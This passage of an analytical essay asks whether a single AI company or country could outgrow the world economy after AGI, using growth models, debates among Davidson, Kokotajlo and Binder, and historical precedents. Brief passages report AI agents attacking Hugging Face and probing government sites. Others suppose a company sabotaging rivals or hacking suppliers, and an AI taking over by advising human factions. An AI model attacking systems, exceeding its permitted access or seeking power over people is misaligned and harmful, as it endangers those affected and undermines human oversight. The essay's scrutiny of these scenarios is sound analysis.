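Davidson thinks a country might accept the loss because it would be brief compared with the dominance that followed. By his equation, the loss would be brief only if growth were already very fast. An economy that loses two thirds of its output also loses two thirds of its growth rate. It would take about four weeks to regain its old size if it had been about to double within a week, but 67 years if it had been growing at 3% a year. A leader would do better to keep trading until late in the process, or to separate gradually, which Davidson considers especially plausible. With gradual separation, its output would never fall, although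 it would grow more slowly for a while.

### Keeping inventions at home

Davidson finds the objection from technological diffusion more convincing than the others. A leader has to discover new technology, while the countries behind it can start from a finished product. This helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for decades.

AI spreads the same way. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying American training methods and improving on them.

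A government that wanted to keep its country's know-how from spreading would have to stop its companies from selling abroad. Each sale makes the buyer and the seller richer, but it also helps the buyer's country learn how to make the product, and the seller has little reason to charge for that knowledge. A ban would make the leading country poorer now in exchange for a larger share of the world economy later.

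Davidson doubts that the United States would currently accept this exchange, because its companies compete for foreign customers and many Americans would dislike making other democracies poorer. He thinks the necessary coordination could come from a small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI systems, or from an American-led bloc that set out to outgrow authoritarian countries. He regards export controls on AI chips as a start toward the second.

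Even a leader that guarded its designs might have its best technology built elsewhere. Suppose an American AI designs a much better robot. The quickest way to mass-produce it is to direct workers and machines in existing factories, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, for example, so the new robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there.

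If several AI companies offered the same advice, the German firms might keep most of the profit. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and perhaps buy the factories over time. This difference matters for claim (c), which counts only the output that the project owns or directs. The German government could tax the factories in either case.

How much of a lead survives copying depends on how long the copying takes. If a follower reaches each level of output a time L after the leader, and output doubles in a time D, then the leader produces

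2^(L/D)

times as much as the follower. With a lag of six months, the leader is 1.4 times as large if output doubles every year, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month. Diffusion that would be quick enough to keep countries level today might therefore be far too slow after AGI.

### Would a winning bloc hold together?

Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of those 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and people who expected this might refuse to join the bloc.

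Davidson thinks that a common ideology could keep a bloc of countries together, and that a national government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away. The members of a bloc might also use AI to make promises they could not break, or accept the risk of a split. A split is less of a danger for a company than for an alliance, because shareholders can't leave and take some of the company's factories with them.

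Davidson's conclusion about countries holds only if the leader has more than half of world output, accepts a temporary loss, coordinates its own companies and blocks diffusion. He considers the argument pretty strong for a trading bloc but is unsure whether diffusion would stop any country or bloc from exceeding 90% of world output.

### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest could produce vastly more than all the others if it had enough raw materials. Davidson doesn't know whether the first country into space could take nearly all the resources there. If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the new resources, its share would stay the same.

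Claiming resources in space could still make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output would eventually run out of technology to discover, and the others would then catch up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, the others could copy all its technology and still have far smaller economies.

### One company against 400 trillion dollars

According to Davidson, a company could outgrow the rest of the world only if it had a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. By then AI would do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's mental labour.

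It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) before a rival caught up. Forethought's article puts the world's productive capital at about 400 trillion dollars, based on annual output of 100 trillion and four dollars of capital for each dollar of output. Nobody could buy half of that. A company that spent a trillion dollars a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, would buy only about a quarter of one percent of the total each year.

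The company would have to build capital that builds more capital. Davidson generously lets it start with 1 trillion dollars' worth and gives it another nine months before it loses its monopoly. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with

1 trillion × 2^9 = 512 trillion dollars

which is more than the 400 trillion elsewhere. The margin has since narrowed. With the IMF's figure of 126.3 trillion dollars for world output in 2026, the same method gives about 505 trillion dollars of capital. These sums only make sense as quantities valued at today's prices, because machines that copied themselves every month would soon be very cheap.

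If the capital doubled once a year instead, the company would need about 8.6 years to grow 400-fold, or nine years to do so relative to everyone else if their capital grew by 2.6% a year. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, so he concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't. He thought a company did have one advantage over a country, since it can more easily refuse trades that would help its rivals.

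He later corrected this estimate in the company's favour. He had assumed that the company had to overtake everyone else before they also had AGI. After that, their much larger stock of capital would let them build more robots, learn more from building them and soon have better technology. He came to think that much smarter AI might learn more from each robot it built. The company would then not need monthly doubling until its burst of software progress ended, and by that time it would have better AI and more experience with robots.

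Davidson suggested that the effort behind better manufacturing might take the form K^a × C^b, where K is physical capital, C is mental labour, and a and b add up to 1. If the two have equal weight, a company with 1/400 as much capital as everyone else can learn as fast as they do if it has 400 times as much mental labour. If capital has a weight of three quarters, the company needs 64 million times as much mental labour. The correction therefore helps the company a great deal only if thinking can replace most of the experience that manufacturers get from making things. Considering only the economics, Davidson still thinks the company probably would not outgrow the rest of the world.

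### How fast could factories copy themselves?

The most detailed estimates come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Binder starts with official tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry uses, replaces the workers with robots and computers, and assumes no other new technology. He then calculates how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

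An automated economy would double about once a year. Today's economy can't grow that fast because new factories need people to work in them, whereas an automated economy can manufacture its workers. A 30,000-dollar robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing 30 dollars an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds the obstacles one at a time. The doubling times below are for factories that run day and night except for realistic stops for maintenance.

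| Assumptions, each added to those before | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Workers cost nothing | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 10.5 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

The price of robots makes little difference, while consumption nearly doubles the time. This suggests that a country could outgrow another without better technology by reinvesting more of its output. In one of Binder's examples, two automated economies start at the same size, and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if it reinvested everything. The first does so, while the second reinvests only half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. If nothing changed, it would produce 99% of their combined output in less than twelve years.

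A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also allows production methods to change. An automated mining company would need no offices for its managers and no cabs in its trucks. It would also buy cheaper machines that wore out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some methods from 1947 would become attractive again because they used more labour and less machinery. With all these changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, and he thinks methods people have already used can't make growth much faster than that.

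Other writers expect much shorter doubling times. Hanson wrote in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. This is far faster than Binder's result, perhaps because Binder also counts the mines, power stations and buildings that the factories need. A reader of Binder's series got five weeks by assuming that most machinery could be made five times smaller and so work faster. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They expect AI to direct human workers first, then machines to copy themselves, and finally manufacturers to place individual atoms precisely. A commenter on Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* proposes living machines, since fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days.

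The table shows how long a company with $1 trillion of capital would take to reach $400 trillion at some of these rates, if the rest of the world did not grow.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to grow 400-fold |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Davidson's company case | 8.6 months |
| Five weeks | A reader's miniature machines | 10 months |
| Four months | Binder's fastest, with known methods | 2.9 years |
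| Eight months | Binder's slowest, with known methods | 5.8 years |
| One year | Binder's headline figure | 8.6 years |
| 26 months | Binder, with consumption | 19 years |

Construction time alone makes monthly doubling very hard to believe with anything like present technology. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is about as fast as anyone builds a large plant. Because a builder spends the money gradually, the average dollar is spent nearly three months before the factory produces anything. In an economy that doubles every month, the factories that open today would have been paid for when the economy was about an eighth of its present size. Each dollar of capital would therefore have to produce about 66 dollars' worth of new capital a year, instead of about 8 if building took no time. In Binder's economy, each dollar produces only about 1.4 dollars' worth a year after replacing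 what wears out, even with free workers and machines that never stop.

Doubling times might instead shrink as the technology improved. One of Davidson's readers calculated that a company could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still finish in nine months if its production speed doubled with every three doublings of its capital. That starting rate is easier to reach than monthly doubling, but still faster than any of Binder's estimates.

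The company would also need the right mixture of industries. Binder's fastest-growing economy is about 20% construction and 17% machinery, with large shares of metals, vehicles and electronics. A technology company that bought a trillion dollars' worth of data centres would have very little of these industries. When Binder modelled the change from today's American economy to this mixture, electricity generation took about four years to double and another two to double again.

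Binder's calculations show what an automated economy could do, but not what its owners would choose to do. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made this objection and thought his work provided very little evidence about how likely such growth was. In his essay, Binder responds to a related worry by arguing that countries and companies that reinvested less than their competitors would fall behind, so most would reinvest heavily. If he is right, fast growth is more likely for everyone, which would make it harder for one company to grow much faster than the rest.

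### Kokotajlo's case for a small leader

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, thinks Davidson overestimates how readily technology would spread. In the discussion of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that people copy technology at human speed. If a leader progressed at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers who took two months to copy a product would end up about 17 years of ordinary progress behind. He also expects fewer leaks, because no human employee would know the important secrets.

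Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier does the same kind of work as an inventor but has more clues. He agreed that spying would decline, but he thought most technology spread because companies sold their products and published their results.

They had been imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had superintelligent AI, while Davidson had pictured European firms using American AI as well as Chinese AI that was six months behind. Davidson then conceded that if software progressed as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lag might be like facing 1,000 times as many researchers who were much cleverer and thought four times as fast. Firms with the older AI might well be unable to keep up.

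But Davidson added that software progress must eventually level off, and the followers would then get AI that was about as good. If factories still needed years to spread across the world, the followers would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects software growth and industrial growth to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the useful capital. This part of their disagreement depends on the doubling times in the table above. Binder's estimates would give the followers years to recover.

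Kokotajlo also thinks a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He withdrew a version of the example in which Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, because he thought the Americans would catch up fairly quickly.

In his view, a company could do it alone by trading. It would sell software, medicines, films and games, and use the money to buy raw materials and labour. It would then build advanced robots and factories, which it would keep rather than sell. Eventually it would produce more than everyone else combined and no longer need money.

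Davidson replied that the company would need help from chip-industry suppliers such as ASML. ASML could demand a large part of the profits or wait six months for a rival with similar AI. Kokotajlo suggested that the company could hack ASML, buy it, hire its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubted this, because ASML keeps important data offline and in its employees' heads, and its factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. Going around ASML would delay the company by months.

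The suppliers' share could decide the outcome. A company that had to give its suppliers half of all new capital would never own more than half of the total, however fast the total grew. Davidson accepts what he considers Kokotajlo's best argument, that ASML's position would be much weaker if the AI company could keep everyone else from developing superintelligent AI for years, perhaps by sabotage.

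In Kokotajlo's most extreme scenario, superintelligent AI bypasses most existing industry. It designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, tests the designs in thousands of laboratories at once, and has the machines working within three months. He puts the probability of this between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agrees that it is above 5%. Evidence from existing industry can't confirm or exclude the scenario, since Binder's tables describe only methods that people have used.

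### Would anyone keep a monopoly for that long?

In Davidson's calculation, the company keeps its monopoly for nine months after acquiring its first trillion dollars of capital. Leads in AI have been much shorter. In Epoch AI's data from 2025 and 2026, the best models that anyone can download were about four months behind the leading ones, and the median stay at the top of Epoch's capability index was about seven weeks.

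The next table uses the formula for copying to show how much larger a leader would become than one follower that took the same path after a delay.

| Leader's head start | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every four months | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Four months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| Nine months | 1.7 times | 4.8 times | 512 times |

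Only the last figure exceeds the 400-fold growth the company needs. With leads as short as those Epoch AI measured, no single company would outgrow the world even if capital doubled every month. But these leads date from a time when people still did much of the research, and a seven-week lead could give a larger advantage if AI research accelerates.

Rivals have kept up with the leading AI companies partly because those companies sell access to their models. Rivals can train on a model's answers instead of rediscovering how its developer got it to produce them. If a company kept its best model for internal use, rivals could not do this, and they would also lose most of the clues that come from a public launch.

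A company that kept its best models private would also hide its lead, because public rankings can only include models that outsiders can test. METR had to go inside Anthropic to see results for Anthropic's unreleased models. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't tell from the rankings how far ahead either company is. The true lead could be larger or smaller than it looks, since several rivals hold models back.

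A company that needs a trillion dollars' worth of equipment would lose revenue by keeping its AI secret. Anthropic, which earns nearly all its money by letting others use its models, will probably have revenue of about 50 billion dollars in 2026. Even if it had no costs, it would need twenty years of sales at that level to buy the equipment. Kokotajlo's company avoids this problem by selling the AI's products instead of the AI, but it would first have to become very good at making medicines, films and games. It could also borrow against its future dominance, but lenders who believed it would become dominant would also have to believe it would still pay them once it no longer needed anybody's money.

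### Who could interrupt the growth?

A company could not hide a hundred trillion dollars' worth of factories, so governments would see it growing. If its capital doubled every month, the company would go from 1% of the world's capital to half in about six and a half months. Governments have sometimes acted that quickly in emergencies. If its capital doubled every year, governments would have about six and a half years to tax the company, break it up, take it over or help its competitors. Davidson expects the company to lobby hard against these measures, and he thinks governments would have strong national security reasons to intervene, because the same factories could make weapons.

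The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips and, according to Binder, temporarily controlled exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after the model's release. Such controls slow foreign rivals, so they may help a domestic leader, but they also take away some of its customers.

Companies have interrupted their own progress too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A two-week pause uses up more than a quarter of a seven-week lead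 if competitors keep working.

Binder doubts that governments could stop an industrial explosion for long. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China could build a far larger industry. This is a good argument against expecting the whole world to abstain, but a much weaker one for expecting a single company to outgrow the rest of the world, because places that allowed the robots would compete with it.

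A company also needs land, power and legal protection from at least one government. If that government supported it, as Davidson and Kokotajlo imagine in some of their scenarios, the company would be much harder to stop. But the government would probably want a large share of the output or control over how the company used it, so the result would be closer to a country outgrowing the world than a company doing so.

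## Has any project, company or country grown this way before?

No project or company has produced more than a small part of the world's output, and no country has produced half of it at any date for which historians have an estimate. In the best-known estimates, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, China had the highest share. It produced about a third of the world's output in 1820, mainly because more than a third of the world's people lived there.

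Several projects, companies and countries did meet one of the conditions in Bostrom's argument, though. Some used their own products to improve their work, and some got far ahead of everyone else.

### A laboratory that built its own tools

Douglas Engelbart's laboratory probably came closer than any other project of its time to deliberate self-improvement, with people doing the work that Bostrom assigns to an AI. In 1962, at the Stanford Research Institute, Engelbart proposed building computer tools for people who work with information, starting with the people who build such tools. In a process he called bootstrapping, his programmers would use each version of the system to write the next.

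In December 1968, Engelbart's team showed an audience in San Francisco a mouse, on-screen windows, links between documents, and two people in different places editing one text while they talked by video. The team used the system, NLS, for its own daily work. Few office workers had anything similar until after Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984, so in some respects the team was about sixteen years ahead.

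Engelbart's lead brought him nothing like the success that Hanson's imaginary UberTool company expected. NLS made it quicker to write and organise text and code, but his programmers still had to decide what to build and find out whether it worked. They also relied on outsiders for computers and for money, mostly from the American government. The cheap chips that eventually made the mouse common came from other companies.

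In the early 1970s several of Engelbart's best people moved to a new Xerox laboratory nearby and took their knowledge with them. Government funding shrank, and in 1977 the institute sold his system, NLS. It took a long time to learn and never spread the way the mouse did. Engelbart's team did use its tools to build better ones, but each round of improvement seems to have added too little to the next.

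### Two crash programmes

Governments can concentrate far more effort on one project than a laboratory can. The United States spent about 0.4% of its output on the Manhattan Project in the peak year, and about the same share on Apollo. Today that share would be about $125 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's 2026 computing budget of about $50 billion.

The AI industry as a whole has gone well beyond 0.4%. The four largest technology companies plan to invest an amount equal to more than 2% of American output in 2026, although they spend some of it abroad. This is closer to the railway boom, when American railway investment rose from 0.2% of output in 1830 to a peak of 2.6% in 1854, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Many competing companies built those railways, and none of them came to dominate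 the economy.

The Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on atomic weapons from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Soviet spies inside the project helped to shorten that monopoly. Nothing in the project resembled Bostrom's loop, because an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design a better one.

Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the monopoly could have led to world domination. Joshua Fox thought the United States might have achieved it by attacking Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Another reader, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace thought domination plausible for the country but hard for any small group within it. The scientists who built the bomb had little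 control over it. In July 1945, seventy of them signed a petition asking the president not to use it unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but the petition had no effect.

Economic size gave a country less control over others once they had nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this point to Davidson in the discussion of Forethought's article. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. Davidson answered that a country that outgrew all the others would probably also develop technology that could disable their weapons. He may be right about future technology, but the history since 1949 does not support his prediction.

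The Apollo program shows that a lead can last without growing. The United States first landed people on the Moon in 1969. No other country has done so, which means the American lead has lasted more than half a century. But the landings did little to make further landings cheaper or to pay for them, and the United States stopped in 1972.

### The largest companies

General Motors' sales in 1955 were $12.4 billion, equal to about 3% of American output. Walmart's sales in its 2025 financial year were equal to about 0.6% of world output. Both figures are sales, so they overstate the companies' own output. A state company that sells a natural resource can be much larger relative to its own country's economy. Saudi Aramco's revenue in 2022 was about $600 billion, equal to more than half of Saudi Arabia's output but only about 0.6% of the world's.

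Three older companies are more useful as precedents, because each of them dominated something for decades.

| Company | Reach at its height | Main source of growth | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | Ruled most of India | Trade monopoly, conquest and taxes | Parliament removed its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and its rule in 1858 |
| Standard Oil | About 90% of American oil refining | Low costs, deals with railways, buying rivals | New oil fields and competitors, then a Supreme Court order in 1911 |
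| Bell System | About four fifths of American telephones | Protected monopoly, with its own research and factories | Antitrust settlement that split it up in 1984 |

The East India Company probably governed a larger share of the world economy than any other company has. It gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000. Maddison estimated that India produced 16% of world output in 1820, so the Company may have governed a tenth of the world economy or more. But Indian farmers and weavers produced that output, and the Company took part of it in tax. India's share was also falling, from 24% in 1700 to 12% in 1870, so the Company grew by taking over an economy that was shrinking relative to the rest of the world, which is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom describes.

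A company can dominate an industry and still be a small part of the economy. Standard Oil refined about nine tenths of America's oil around 1880, but even in the early twentieth century the entire refining industry accounted for less than 1% of the country's output.

The Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, fits Bostrom's argument better than the other two because it supplied an unusually large part of its own inputs. Bell Labs did its research, and Western Electric made its equipment. In 1947 Bell Labs also invented the transistor, arguably the most important invention of the century. Even so, Bell's revenue in 1983 was only about 2% of American output.

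Bell began selling licences for the transistor in 1952, for 25,000 dollars each, while an antitrust suit against it was pending. A settlement in 1956 required it to license its existing patents free of charge and kept it out of most other businesses, including computers. The transistor proved to be worth far more in computers than in telephones, and Bell later bought much better chips from an industry it had helped create. A telephone company that kept the transistor secret would have had to invent the microchip, the personal computer and everything else that thousands of outsiders did with it. A defender of Bostrom could still fairly say that the law forced Bell to share the invention, and that a company free to hoard it might have done better.

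Governments ended or limited all three companies, though not quickly. The East India Company ruled Bengal for 93 years, Standard Oil led its industry for about three decades, and the Bell System lasted for most of a century. These precedents suggest that governments eventually act against a dominant company, but not that a government could do so within six months.

### Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests, often cited as examples of a small group defeating a far larger society, had help from local allies, smallpox and civil war. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. By the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, tens of thousands of local allies were fighting beside fewer than a thousand Spaniards, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders the year before. Francisco Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war, and had 168 men when he captured the emperor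 in 1532.

In Grace's discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo replied to the objection that the Spaniards' local allies did much of the fighting. He argued that an AI trying to take over the world would have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions with the AI advising one of them. This is a good answer about allies, but it does less to answer the point about disease, which the Spaniards did not plan and which did more damage than any of their weapons.

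The Spanish conquests are examples of seizure, however the Spaniards won. Spain took over two empires and some of the richest silver mines in the world, but Maddison estimates that its own share of world output was about 2% in 1500, 1600 and 1700.

One of Davidson's readers used the period to question whether German manufacturers could keep most of the profit from advice given by competing AI companies. The reader pointed out that in 1500 most of the world's labour and raw materials were outside Europe, and that several European nations competed for them, yet Europeans ended up with most of the gains. That is broadly what happened, but Europeans got much of their share by force, so we can't infer from it how a peaceful bargain between an AI company and a factory owner would turn out.

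### Britain's head start

Britain is the best example of a country that pulled ahead by producing more. Its industries also supplied one another. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, the coal fuelled ironworks, and the iron went into more steam engines.

Forethought's article says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Maddison's figures agree with those endpoints, but they put Britain at about 3% by 1700, before any steam-powered factories existed, and at 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. Industrialisation could therefore reasonably be credited with about a threefold rise. If the United States grew threefold relative to everyone else, it would go from a quarter of world output to a half, which is only just enough for Davidson's argument.

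The figure for 1500 is also the least reliable. Broadberry notes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's pre-1870 data contain a large amount of "guesstimation". Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003) acknowledges that the best evidence for the centuries before 1820 is about population. If Britain's true share in 1500 was 1.5% instead of 1%, the rise to 1900 was a little over fivefold.

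The pattern is different in manufacturing. The shares of world manufacturing output in the table come from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* and match the estimates of the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
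| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Europe as a whole | 23.2% | 28.1% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| South Asia | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Britain's share rose twelvefold in 130 years, so Davidson's figure of eightfold is too low for manufacturing. Bairoch also estimated that by the 1850s British factories made about two thirds of the world's output in the newest industries. At about the same time, Britain had a fifth of all manufacturing and less than a tenth of world output. An AI company could similarly dominate AI but have only a modest share of everything else.

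Europe and the United States together outgrew the rest of the world in manufacturing, raising their share from 23% to 86% in 150 years. But these countries were rivals that copied one another, so their growth supports Davidson's argument about blocs better than his argument about single countries. It offers very little evidence that a single company could do the same.

Britain tried to keep its methods at home. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but the methods still spread. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed for America in 1789 and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island.

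Bairoch also compared industrial output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. In his figures, from a table published by Macmillan, Britain rose from 25 in 1830 to 64 in 1860. Belgium, the next most industrialised country, was at 28 in 1860, a little under thirty years behind Britain. Britain's industrial output per person took about 22 years to double, so that lead made it only 2.3 times as industrialised as Belgium.

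The United States overtook Britain on this scale between 1900 and 1913. Copying factories only partly explains why Britain lost its overall lead. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, the United States and Germany overtook Britain more because workers left farming and services changed than because their manufacturing productivity rose relative to Britain's.

### Catching up with the United States

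After 1945 the United States held a larger lead than Britain ever had. Maddison puts its share of world output at 27% in 1950, and Bairoch puts its share of world manufacturing at almost 45% in 1953. The country had grown quickly during the war, but its share was also high because the war had ruined Japan, Germany and much of the rest of Europe.

By 1980 the American share of world manufacturing had fallen to 31.5%, although American factories were producing far more than in 1953. Japan's income per person rose from a fifth of the American level in 1950 to more than two thirds in 1973. Japanese companies bought a lot of foreign technology, and the small Tokyo company that became Sony was among the firms that paid Bell 25,000 dollars for a transistor licence. China started later, and its share of world output has risen from about 5% in 1973 to around a fifth now.

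The American government gave its allies aid and access to its markets to help them catch up, because it wanted them strong against the Soviet Union. A country that set out to outgrow the world would try to hold others back. Japan's fast recovery is therefore better evidence of how quickly followers can grow when the leader is willing than of how much a leader could prevent.

The spread of industry to other countries has been good at preventing any one country from dominating, but it has been slow and incomplete, and it has not made countries equal. Bénétrix and his co-authors found that manufacturing in poorer countries grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, about two centuries after Britain began to industrialise. Less industrialised countries tended to catch up with the leaders only between 1920 and 1990. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth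 now.

### A second Great Divergence?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the gap that opened between industrial countries and the rest. The Council of Economic Advisers asks in a paper whether AI will cause a second one. The Council works for President Trump, and it argues for American dominance in AI and ends the paper by praising his policies. The paper's data are still useful, but they mostly describe the present and don't measure the first divergence.

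According to the paper, many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years. The European Union's share of world output, at purchasing power parity, fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025.

The leading countries in AI are far ahead in equipment but not in know-how. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of large AI clusters. Only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, but the seventh, Israel, was just 11 months behind. Use has spread further, with middle-income countries accounting for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, although low-income countries accounted for less than 1%.

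The Council also lists forecasts of how much AI will add to output. Excluding those that assume AI could do all human work, they range from about 1% to 45% over roughly a decade or longer. If the United States got the full 45% and every other country got nothing, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%. So none of these forecasts is high enough for a country to produce more than the rest of the world combined.

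The paper cites a model by Hanson in which output grows by at least 45% a year once AI can do all human work. If the United States alone grew that fast, and everyone else grew by 2.6% a year, the United States would produce more than half of world output in a little over three years. The Council mostly sets this case aside as outside its scope, but it is the case Bostrom and Davidson are arguing about.

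### Did the first farmers and factory owners keep their gains?

In a 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson fitted two million years of estimates for the whole human economy with a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. The table uses rounded figures from that paper and his later writing.

| Way of life | Output doubled about every | Speed-up |
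|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

If a new growth mode brought a speed-up in the same range as the previous two transitions, output would double every three weeks to three months. This is weak evidence, as Hanson acknowledges, because it rests on only two transitions.

Maddison's figures suggest that growth sped up more gradually than the table shows, starting before factories appeared and continuing long afterwards. The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* reports that between 1000 and 1820 population rose fourfold and income per person by about half. Output therefore grew about sixfold, doubling roughly every 320 years, which is much faster than Hanson's average for farming. Over the whole millennium, world output grew almost 300-fold, so it must have grown about 50-fold after 1820, doubling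 about every 32 years.

Early farmers gained a considerable advantage over their neighbours. DNA from ancient skeletons shows that the first farmers in much of Europe descended mostly from people who had come from what is now Turkey. Farming families had more surviving children, spread, and largely displaced or absorbed the hunters. But people also invented farming separately in China, Mexico and several other places, and no village or kingdom kept it to itself. Farming reached Britain about 2,500 years after it reached Greece, long enough for an economy that doubles every 900 years to grow roughly sevenfold.

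Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning machines helped start the factory system, lost his main patents in court in 1785, and competitors freely adopted his methods. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. An AI project would have to keep a far larger share to produce most of the world's output.

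In both transitions, the gains were less concentrated than Bostrom expects for AI. The strongest example for Bostrom's view is Yudkowsky's older precedent, our ancestors' growing lead over chimpanzees, but that lead took hundreds of thousands of years to develop and is hard to compare with a company's growth.

### How often does a technology leap ahead?

A project could gain a large lead if its technology suddenly became much better than anyone else's. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looked for such leaps in nearly forty technological trends. For each new record, the researchers worked out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to reach it.

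The researchers found ten leaps that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first atomic bombs, the telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight over it, the enormous steamship *Great Eastern*, and a material that conducted electricity without resistance at an unusually high temperature. About a third of the trends they studied had at least one large leap. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because they picked many of the trends after someone had suggested that they contained a leap.

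Large leaps do happen, so Bostrom's fast takeoff isn't absurd on this evidence. But none of the ten made its owner economically dominant. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship and was most useful for laying the Atlantic cable of 1866, which was another of the ten. A technology can also leap on one measure and change very little on the one that matters for production. Atomic bombs released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, a leap worth thousands of years of previous progress, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in explosive power per dollar.

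The essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* reaches a similar conclusion from more familiar inventions. Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Bill Gates all got rich, but the balance of power between countries stayed about the same, and every developed country now has electricity, cars and computers. The essay treats nuclear weapons as an exception because countries without the first atomic bomb had nothing comparable, whereas countries without the first stealth bomber had planes that were only slightly worse.

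According to the essay, AI resembles the bomber unless it can improve itself past some threshold almost overnight, in which case a six-month lead could become impossible to close. The examples of Edison and Benz therefore can't settle the dispute, because they are good evidence about AI only if we already believe that AI has no such threshold.

### What can an empty record show?

How much the absence of past cases should count depends on which cases we compare with AI. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for this kind of problem. After n attempts without a success, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

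1 / (n + 2)

The rule gives a 25% chance that one actor comes to dominate the next transition if we count only Hanson's two transitions, about 8% if we count ten famous projects and companies, and about 0.01% if we count ten thousand large companies. The history is the same in each case, so we can't get an answer from the rule until we decide which of these groups AI most resembles.

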